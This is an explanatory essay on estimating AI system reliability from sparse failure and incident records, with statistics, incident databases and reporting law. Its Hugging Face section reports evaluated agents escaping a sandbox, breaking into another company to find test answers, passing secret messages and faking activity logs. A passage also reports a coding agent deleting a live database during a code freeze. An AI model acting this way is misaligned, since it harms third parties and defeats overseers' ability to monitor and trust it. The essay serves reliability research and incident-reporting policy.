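# Estimating AI Reliability When Failure Data Are Scarce: Incident Records, Privacy Limits and Error Injection

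## What a reliability estimate needs

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers have long estimated it for engines, disk drives and light bulbs by running many of them and counting how many break. AI systems now drive taxis, answer customers and move money, and the people who buy, insure or regulate them would like the same kind of estimate. It is hard to produce because good systems fail rarely, and the companies that hold the records of failures and of use seldom publish both. Researchers therefore work with partial records. They also cause errors on purpose, in real or simulated systems, to study the effects.

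*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) defines reliability in terms of failure, time and environment. Anyone estimating reliability has to make a choice about each.

### A refund agent that sometimes pays the wrong person

A retailer might use an AI agent, a language model that can call software tools and act on the results, to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, finds the payment details and instructs the payment system to send the money, which occasionally goes to the wrong person.

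Suppose two customers share a name and the lookup tool returns the wrong customer's record. That bad return is a **fault**, the cause of a possible error. The agent now has the wrong account number in its working memory, which is an **error**, a wrong state inside the system. The agent may still check the account against the order and correct the mistake. If it doesn't, and the payment goes to the wrong account, that is a **failure**, an event in which the whole system does not do what it is meant to do.

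Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count unacceptable conduct as a failure even when the outcome is right. An agent that pays the right person after opening files it had no permission to open has therefore failed. They would count it as reliable behaviour when an agent stops and passes a doubtful case to a human. A retailer might disagree if the agent passed on half its cases. Either position is workable, but the retailer has to choose one before anyone starts counting failures.

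A failure count also needs a denominator, **exposure**, which is the amount of use during which failures could occur. For this agent, exposure could be measured in refund requests, tool calls or task-hours (hours the agent spends working). Hong and colleagues suggest miles for cars and the number of calls for an algorithm. The **failure rate** is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and it means little without its unit. For example, if the agent handles ten refunds an hour, one wrong payment per 100,000 task-hours is one per million refunds. Public collections of AI incidents usually lack exposure data, so Pan and colleagues decline to compute rates from them.

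The failure rate can change over time. For example, wrong lookups may become common for a week after the retailer merges two customer databases, until someone repairs the tool. The failure rate at a given moment is called the **intensity**, and it can depend on the time, the conditions and earlier failures.

A reliability estimate also depends on the **operational profile**, which is the mix of tasks, inputs and conditions that a system meets in use, with their frequencies. Suppose the retailer's agent misdirects 1 in 100,000 ordinary refunds, but 1 in 500 when the customer has just changed bank details. If 1% of requests follow such a change, the agent sends about 3 wrong payments per 100,000 requests. If the share rises to 10%, the same agent sends about 21.

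Reliability differs from benchmark accuracy because it depends on the mix of requests the agent receives in use. A benchmark with equal numbers of the two kinds of request would give this agent 99.9%, which matches neither of the rates above because those rates are for different mixes. Pan and colleagues call average benchmark accuracy a measure of capability. They want a reliability claim to include a failure definition, an operating envelope (the conditions under which the claim holds) and documented evidence. A benchmark score can be part of the evidence, but it doesn't specify the operating envelope.

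### What failure data look like

The retailer could keep its records in several forms, which differ in the analyses they allow later. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes these forms and introduces DR-AIR, a public repository of AI reliability data. The simplest form records whether each refund passed or failed. Count data give the number of wrong payments in a period, such as four in March. Time-to-failure data give the hours each copy of the agent ran before its first wrong payment. Repeated-event data give the time of every wrong payment, since an agent usually stays in use after an error.

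Zheng and colleagues also list continuous scores, which are common in AI work, and gradual degradation like tyre wear, which they had not yet found in AI reliability data.

The richer forms convert into the poorer ones and never back again. A log of times yields monthly counts, but no one can recover the times from the counts. For repeated events the usual model is a Poisson process with a changing intensity,

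λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) exp(xᵢ′β),

where λ₀(t) is a baseline that all units share, xᵢ lists facts about unit i, such as its software version, and β measures how much each fact matters. A retailer that kept only monthly totals, with no versions attached, could not fit it.

Most records also stop too early. Suppose the retailer watches five copies of the agent for up to 1,000 hours each. One makes its first wrong payment at 200 hours and another at 700, and the retailer retires each of them at that point. The other three reach 1,000 hours without a wrong payment. Statisticians call those three runs **right-censored** because observation ended before a failure, so the time to failure is known only to be above 1,000 hours. Averaging the two known times gives one failure every 450 hours, which underestimates the agent's reliability because it ignores the good evidence from the three runs without a failure.

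With a constant failure rate λ, a run that fails at time t contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood (the probability of the data, seen as a function of the rate), and a run that ends at time t without failing contributes e^(−λt). For r failures in T total hours, the product of these terms is λʳe^(−λT), which is largest at λ = r/T. The 2 failures in 3,900 hours here give an estimated rate of one failure every 1,950 hours, less than a quarter of the rate that the careless average implies.

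### No failures at all

If no run fails, r = 0 and the best estimate of the failure rate is zero, which nobody should believe. A more useful figure is the highest failure rate that would still give a reasonable probability of seeing no failures.

At a constant rate λ, the probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). Set that to 5% and solve:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper limit, because any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. To claim no more than one wrong payment per 100,000 task-hours, the retailer therefore needs about 300,000 failure-free hours. One agent working around the clock would take 34 years. A thousand copies would take twelve and a half days, which is an advantage of software over aircraft engines. However, the copies must work on fresh cases from the real mix of customers, because replaying the same requests a thousand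 times adds hardly any information.

A single wrong payment in those 300,000 hours raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the retailer then needs roughly 474,000 hours in total with no second failure. Small test sets also give loose bounds. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets all 1,000 benchmark tasks right could still be failing on 3 in every 1,000. The bound assumes that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, and somebody notices every wrong payment.

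### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied this arithmetic to aviation's reliability targets in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that such systems are so expensive that test budgets rarely cover more than ten units.

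Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each bug repaired, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the developers removed six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the aviation target, assuming ten inputs a second. The line reaches the target after 23 bugs are removed. If the line holds that far beyond the data, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

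The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the versions vote. If each version fails once per million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together about 3 times per trillion. But confirming independence requires observing how often two versions fail together, and at these rates that takes as long as testing the whole system. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. AI agents seem to have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that share an underlying model tend to fail on the same cases, so having a second copy check every refund will not reduce the failure rate to its square.

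This doesn't rule out a reliability estimate for the refund agent. Butler and Finelli's argument applies to failure rates below about one per 10 million hours, and the retailer is asking for one per 100,000. Driving is a difficult case in between, because engineers can test cars on real roads but deaths per mile are rare.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to go to prove themselves against American human drivers of 2013. The answer depends on what one counts and what one wants to show:

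| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

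The 275 million miles is again the zero-failure bound, 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. The 8.8 billion miles comes from needing 96 deaths for that precision. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

In December 2025, Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, asked on a system-safety mailing list why Kalra and Paddock assumed only a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before it puts a fleet on the road. Once a hundred thousand cars are on the road, the public is already exposed to the risk, whatever it turns out to be. That seems right, and it matters for the refund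 agent too, though a retailer can reverse a payment.

Strigini objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except the miles it has driven. In 1993, he and Bev Littlewood had framed the problem as updating a prior belief. Failure-free operation adds to the confidence that design reviews and earlier tests have already justified, but for extreme reliability targets it adds almost nothing. For example, an aircraft that averages one accident per billion hours would fly 1,000 hours without an accident with probability 0.999999, and one with a hundred times that accident rate would do so with probability 0.9999. These probabilities are so close that 1,000 accident-free hours barely help distinguish the two aircraft.

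### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's smallest mileage figure for deaths. If none of those miles had involved a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09.

But Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. Most people would not call that a failure of the Waymo system, but a count of all fatal crashes involving a Waymo has to include it, and even one such death raises the upper limit to about 1.75. Whether the claim stands therefore depends on how failure is defined. The comparison is loose in any case, because the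 human figure covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) also notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

The evidence is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, roughly 180 where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes against 58. Although 3 is a small count, the usual Poisson interval around it runs from under 1 to about 9, far below 58. Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's table.

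These figures count crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes and found that another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of them. Including such crashes is reasonable when comparing Waymos with human drivers, who also get rear-ended, but it would greatly overstate the number of system failures.

Waymo chose the benchmark and did the calculations itself, but outside researchers have reached a similar result with a smaller sample. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American car insurers' research body. In the study, Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

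These results apply to the cars that drove those miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles that an older system drove. Suppose earlier versions of the refund agent worked 290,000 hours at one wrong payment per million hours, and a new version has worked 10,000 hours at 50 per million. The expected number of failures in the pooled 300,000 hours is 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.79, so there is about a 45% chance of seeing no failures. The retailer would then announce a limit of 10 per million, although the version now handling refunds fails at five times that rate. Pooled exposure bounds the average rate over the versions, weighted by their hours, and the newest version usually has the fewest hours.

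Miles driven by earlier versions are still useful, since most updates leave most of the system unchanged. An analyst can include them by modeling how the rate changes between versions, but the estimate then depends partly on that model. Analysts also can't assume that each repair helps. Sataua reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after trouble in construction zones, made changes, and began bringing the rides back in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway, and regulators barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so none of this would change the injury figures. Those figures use a benchmark for surface streets in any case, and freeway work zones are a different part of the operational profile.

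### Three substitutes for field data

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a vehicle's reliability through test driving alone, and suggested simulation and accelerated testing as supplements. AI systems have three main substitutes for real-world testing, and each measures something different.

**Simulation** replaces the system's surroundings with a model of them. The retailer, for example, invents a hundred thousand customers and has the agent serve them overnight. This can greatly shorten testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day in service but can process ten a second on the test bench could reach even the aviation target in about 1.3 years. They warn, however, that judging whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Simulated customers also vary only in the ways their designers thought of, so if nobody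 thought to include two customers with the same name, the test will never reveal the failure they would cause.

**Adversarial testing** is a search for inputs that make the system fail. A tester, or another model, might send the agent forged notices of a changed bank account until one works. A success proves that a weakness exists, which the retailer can then repair. It does not give a failure rate, because the tester chose the inputs for being harmful, and real thieves determine how often such inputs occur in use.

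**Error injection** means deliberately putting faults or errors into a real or simulated system to observe the effects. Pan and colleagues group it with adversarial testing as two ways to use input data to make a system fail sooner. Separating the two helps when estimating a rate, because a retailer can measure how often a lookup tool confuses people who share a name, but an attacker adapts, so the frequency of errors they cause can change. The retailer makes the tool return the wrong namesake and counts how often money goes to the wrong person. This gives a conditional failure probability, the chance of a failure given that this fault has occurred.

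Error injection greatly reduces the testing needed. If the agent catches the wrong record in all 600 injected cases, the 3/n rule puts its chance of missing one below 1 in 200. If the tool makes this mistake twice per 1,000 task-hours in real use, and the injected mistakes resemble the real ones, then wrong payments from this cause stay below one per 100,000 task-hours. Without injection, the same bound required 300,000 failure-free hours, although the bound from injection covers only this one fault. The tool's error rate still has to come from records of its real use.

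## Finding out which failures are recorded, and by whom

The retailer's own logs are the best record of how often its lookup tool returns the wrong customer, but hardly anyone outside the company will see them. Outsiders have to work from **incidents**, which are failures or misuses that caused or nearly caused harm and that a database, company or regulator has recorded. Most failures never become incidents, and those that do are not representative of the rest.

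### How a wrong payment stays out of the record

Suppose the refund agent sends $80 to the wrong Maria Lopez. The error can't be recorded until somebody notices it. The Maria Lopez who received the money may keep quiet, and the one who was owed it may assume that refunds are slow. Other AI errors are even easier to miss. In one case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, an AI note-taker reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record. A patient who never learned what was in her notes could not have reported the error.

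If the customer does complain, somebody has to connect the mistake to the AI. A clerk in a hurry will resend the money and log "wrong account", the same label the shop uses for typing errors. Someone could find the bad lookup in the record of the agent's tool calls, but only before the retailer deletes it.

The retailer may then prefer to keep the matter internal. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes such silence to fear of lawsuits. He founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies would share their own cases, but this has mostly not happened. A plaintiff's lawyer would demand to see any honest written account of harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits waiting on the result. McGregor adds that many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and flagged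 outputs, without calling them incidents. These records would be more useful than incident reports for estimating reliability, because they include failures that hurt nobody.

Otherwise, news of a failure leaves the company only if a law requires the retailer to tell a regulator, who may keep the report confidential, or if a journalist writes about the case. One misdirected eighty-dollar refund will lead to neither, but ten thousand in one night might lead to both. The public record therefore overrepresents large or strange failures and contains very little about the small, frequent ones that make up most of a failure rate.

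### Three collections of cases

The AI Incident Database relies on press reports and other public documents. Anyone can suggest a case, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports 1,597 incidents in a copy of the database from 27 July 2026. By 19 September the incident numbers had reached 1697, but these are labels, so the true count may be lower.

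Many of these incidents are not reliability failures. Of five on the AI Incident Database's front page that September, only the false medical note clearly is one. Two concern American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women they knew. A third concerns a man accused of making fake sexual images of a former neighbour, and a fourth concerns an attacker who reportedly planned a stabbing with ChatGPT. What ChatGPT should have refused is debatable, but the licence-plate readers worked as intended. Anyone counting failures has to check the records and exclude such cases. They also have to check the dates, because one of the police cases was added to the database in September 2026 based on a news story from 2022.

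The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software for nearly all the work of recording AI incidents from news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which touch on AI. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then classify each article separately, and if most of an event's articles point to a different label, the event takes that label. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate incident, so long-running stories can inflate the count.

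The OECD gives two daily averages for incidents and hazards, about 10 and about 30. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives roughly 330 a month for 2025, which fits the lower average. A rise in these numbers may only mean that newspapers have become more interested. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some took a growing share of attention while others faded, but this doesn't show whether the events themselves became more or less common.

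The cases most similar to the refund agent's are in a newer collection devoted to AI agents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and other incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records up to 5 September 2026. Each record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. One person assigned the labels and a second, who could see those labels, checked them, so nobody knows how often two independent readers would agree.

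| How the case became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or attempted attack, in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the registry's entries describe things that could go wrong, and almost none of those hurt anyone. The 92 failures without an attacker matter most for reliability. In one of them, from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

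Differences in the mix of record types can exaggerate the link between autonomy and harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 8% of those about simple assistants involved actual harm, against 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records are reported weaknesses or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the groups in the full registry to the same mix of record types, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents.

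One security research site supplied 75 of those 336 records, so the registry partly reflects what that site's author likes to investigate. Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. They calculate no failure rates because they have no exposure data.

### What investors learn

Listed American companies also describe their troubles in the reports they must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for investors. These include an annual report, quarterly reports and a short notice after certain major events. Filings are meant to disclose what is material, which roughly means what a reasonable investor would be likely to consider important. Whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A filing therefore doesn't list everything that went wrong, and a loss that would ruin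 a small firm can be immaterial at Alphabet, Google's parent. The SEC requires a notice of material cybersecurity incidents but had no comparable rule for AI incidents in the years that Chincholikar and Chawla studied.

To find out how many publicly known AI incidents appear in these filings, the researchers matched incidents in the AI Incident Database to listed companies. Of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 companies. Most of the rest involved private firms, organisations they could not identify with confidence, or no named organisation at all. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307.

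For each incident, they searched the company's filings over the following 12 months. Companies specifically described four incidents and mentioned three more only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation. In 278 cases, the company wrote in general terms about that kind of technology or harm, but the language covered both in only 84 of them. They found nothing relevant for the other 22.

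Most of the included incidents were expensive or involved lawyers. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its robotaxi company, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors were included, and the refund agent's mistakes would belong to that group.

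The count of three legal consequences is uncertain because a second coder, working independently, put each of the three cases in a different category. Chincholikar and Chawla accept that the total of seven could be as low as five, but it could also be too low. They read every relevant filing for 40 supposedly undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures, but only 20 of the 40 came from the large group with general language. By the zero-failure arithmetic, 20 clean checks still allow a miss rate of up to 14% in that group, or about 39 incidents. Even with that many misses, more than four in five of the 307 incidents would be absent from the filings. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that this is not evidence of lawbreaking, because most of these incidents may well have been immaterial.

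### What companies must report

Four legal duties come closer to incident reporting proper, and none of them is likely to reach an $80 refund.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires injury or death | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
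| EU AI Act, Article 73, deferred to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, and less for the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
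| US crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles, to the federal road-safety regulator | A crash with the system on during the last 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, a condition that legislators added to some of them while amending the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

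The report can be very short. According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the state must produce an anonymised yearly summary.

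The start date for Article 73 is harder to establish because the law around it has just changed. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to it, lists eleven changes to the AI Act, none of them to the wording of Article 73. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone ones, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so the natural reading is that the reporting duty starts on the same dates. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the rules facing delay when legislators reached their provisional deal. Older guidance still gives August 2026, including the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and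 reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models remain in place. Providers of models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, must report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

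The American crash order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021, handles the question of cause better than the others do. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was to blame, so nobody has to settle what went wrong before filing. As a result, many reports describe cars that other drivers rear-ended. The order covers only crashes, so it excludes the three Waymos that entered a freeway construction closure in November without hitting anything.

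### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safety filters and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

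Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account that blamed an autonomous AI agent, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. A smaller victim might not have noticed the intrusion, or might never have learned whose agents were responsible. Mission Local also mentions a case from May that the public learned about from journalists months later. According to Reuters, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website.

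Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out three of the four categories. Whether the fourth, deception, applies is less clear than his answer suggests.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering evaluations designed to elicit deception, and their reading is closer to the wording. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking within a sandbox. When they wrote in July, it was also unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone. In late August, after the hearing, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a good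 deal like deception.

Even so, the event would have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest condition to meet. They object to the whole design because a developer often cannot know whether an event involved deception, or what it implies about future risk, until someone has investigated, and reports are meant to start that investigation.

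OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with one another. The investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI set its limits. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

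This agent failure is probably as well documented as any in 2026, because the victim published its findings and OpenAI chose to publish some of its own. KQED observes that nobody in government can tell how often similar failures have happened at companies that chose not to disclose them.

### Near misses and safe harbours

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases and rules about which data developers must preserve. The idea of reporting near misses comes from older industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and treats near misses as a main design choice.

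The argument for including near misses is that they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so regulators can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. California's threshold excludes them. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies report only mass casualties or enormous damage, the government learns little it doesn't already know. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach.

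Near-miss reports are more useful for finding causes than for estimating frequencies. NASA has long run a voluntary reporting scheme for aviation, and Kumar and colleagues note its warning that the reports cannot be used to determine a total frequency or a stable trend. The number of reports may double in a year simply because pilots became more willing to write them.

Companies would be more willing to report failures if their reports could not be used against them in court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers who take part in a reporting scheme get a safe harbour, a rule that gives a company some legal protection for what it discloses. GovAI suggests trying such arrangements as pilots. A pilot seems the right scale, because protection broad enough to reassure a company's lawyers might also leave an injured customer without a remedy, and narrowing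 it to prevent that might mean nobody is persuaded to report.

The first objection to broad reporting duties is the burden of compliance. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators say that late technical standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties can also give a company a reason to do fewer risk assessments, if it must report what they find but no law sets a minimum standard for them. McGregor thinks that collecting evidence of harm is politically difficult for governments because it increases the liabilities of powerful companies. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where reporting customs already exist. A security scheme would probably have recorded the Hugging Face breach, but it would miss every wrong refund that involved no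 attacker.

Reporting every near miss would also produce too many reports to be useful. A thousand copies of the refund agent, running continuously, work 8.76 million task-hours a year. At the earlier rates of two bad lookups per 1,000 hours, with at most 1 in 200 getting past the agent, the retailer would have about 17,500 bad lookups and up to 88 wrong payments a year. Every bad lookup is a kind of near miss, but an official who received a form for each would soon stop reading them.

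Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the reporting burden, including periodic reports, anonymised and aggregated figures, and a brief first notice with details to follow. The retailer could file one yearly return listing bad lookups, wrong payments and hours worked. The return would take an afternoon to fill in and could be more useful to a regulator than 17,500 forms.

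## Estimating a failure rate from incomplete records

The retailer's yearly return would list wrong payments and hours worked, which is enough to calculate a failure rate. Most public records of AI failures leave out hours worked and many of the failures.

### Three ways for reports to double

Suppose wrong payments occur at a rate λ per refund, the agent handles E refunds, and each wrong payment gets reported with probability p. If failures are independent, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean

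pλE.

The count depends only on the product of the three quantities, so no one can separate them using the count alone, and collecting more years of counts doesn't help.

Suppose the agent handles 80 million refunds in a year and customers report 20 wrong payments. The next year they report 40. The table gives three explanations for the increase.

| | Refunds | Wrong payments per million | Share reported | Wrong payments | Reports |
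|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 80 million | 1 | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| Year two, if business doubled | 160 million | 1 | 25% | 160 | 40 |
| Year two, if the agent got worse | 80 million | 2 | 25% | 160 | 40 |
| Year two, if complaining got easier | 80 million | 1 | 50% | 80 | 40 |

Only one of these explanations calls for repairing the agent. If the retailer added a "wrong amount?" button to its emails, reports could rise without the agent making more errors. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the expected number of reports were the same in both years, 60 reports would split this unevenly only about 1 time in 70. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists much the same explanations for a doubling of reported AI harms and notes that they call for very different policies.

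If we know the number of refunds, we can estimate a minimum failure rate. Twenty reports in 80 million refunds is 0.25 per million, and the estimated failure rate must be at least that, since p, the fraction of failures that are reported, can't exceed one. If p stays constant, the failure rate rises and falls in proportion to reports per refund. But p often changes, for example after a news story about wrong refunds.

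To estimate p, the retailer needs a second way of finding wrong payments. Checking refunds at random is impractical because a clerk would have to check about a million to find one error. Suppose the accounts department compares suspicious payments with orders and finds 32 errors, 8 of which customers had already reported. Customers reported 25% of the errors the accountants found. If they also reported 25% of the rest, their 20 reports mean there were 80 wrong payments in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging some and counting the tagged fish in a second catch.

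The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If customers and accountants both tend to miss small amounts, their findings will overlap too much, and the estimated total will be too low.

Differences in p also distort the apparent mix of failures. Suppose 10 of the 80 wrong payments are above $1,000, and customers report 9 of those but only 11 of the 70 smaller ones. Large errors then make up 45% of the reports but 12.5% of the failures.

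### Finding a denominator

Santoro thinks self-driving cars largely escape this problem, because regulators can get both crash counts and mileage. Outsiders can't always get both. In March 2026, Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reported that Tesla's latest batch of robotaxi crash reports contained one crash, down from five in the previous batch. Tesla had not published the mileage, so readers couldn't tell whether the cars had become safer or had just driven less. Even with equal mileage, the drop would be weak evidence that the cars had become safer. If the crash rate had stayed the same, six crashes would still split five to one or more unevenly, in either direction, 22% of the time.

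In other fields it isn't clear what to count. Nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but Santoro notes that nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects. For hospitals he considers three denominators: every output of the AI system, every clinical decision it informs, and every patient visit during which it is running. If five patients are harmed in 1,000 hospital stays, and the system produces 200 outputs per stay, the rate is 5 per 1,000 stays or 25 per million outputs. The second figure sounds much better, although both describe the same five patients. A hospital deciding whether to keep the system probably wants harm per stay, while a developer comparing two models might prefer harm per output.

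### What DR-AIR holds

Zheng and colleagues say academics have so little reliability data because developers concentrate on accuracy and speed, universities lack the test facilities that companies have, and companies keep their own test results confidential. The existing public datasets were scattered across disciplines that use different terms for the same things. DR-AIR collects six of them in one free repository, with a description of each.

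| Dataset | What it records | What it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents up to October 2021 | 72 reliability failures, selected by hand from 126 incidents | What causes appear in reported failures? |
| Class-imbalance tests | 252 runs of two classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) | How does accuracy change when some categories are rare in the training data? |
| Attacks on an image classifier | Misclassified images over repeated rounds of attack and retraining | Does retraining restore accuracy? |
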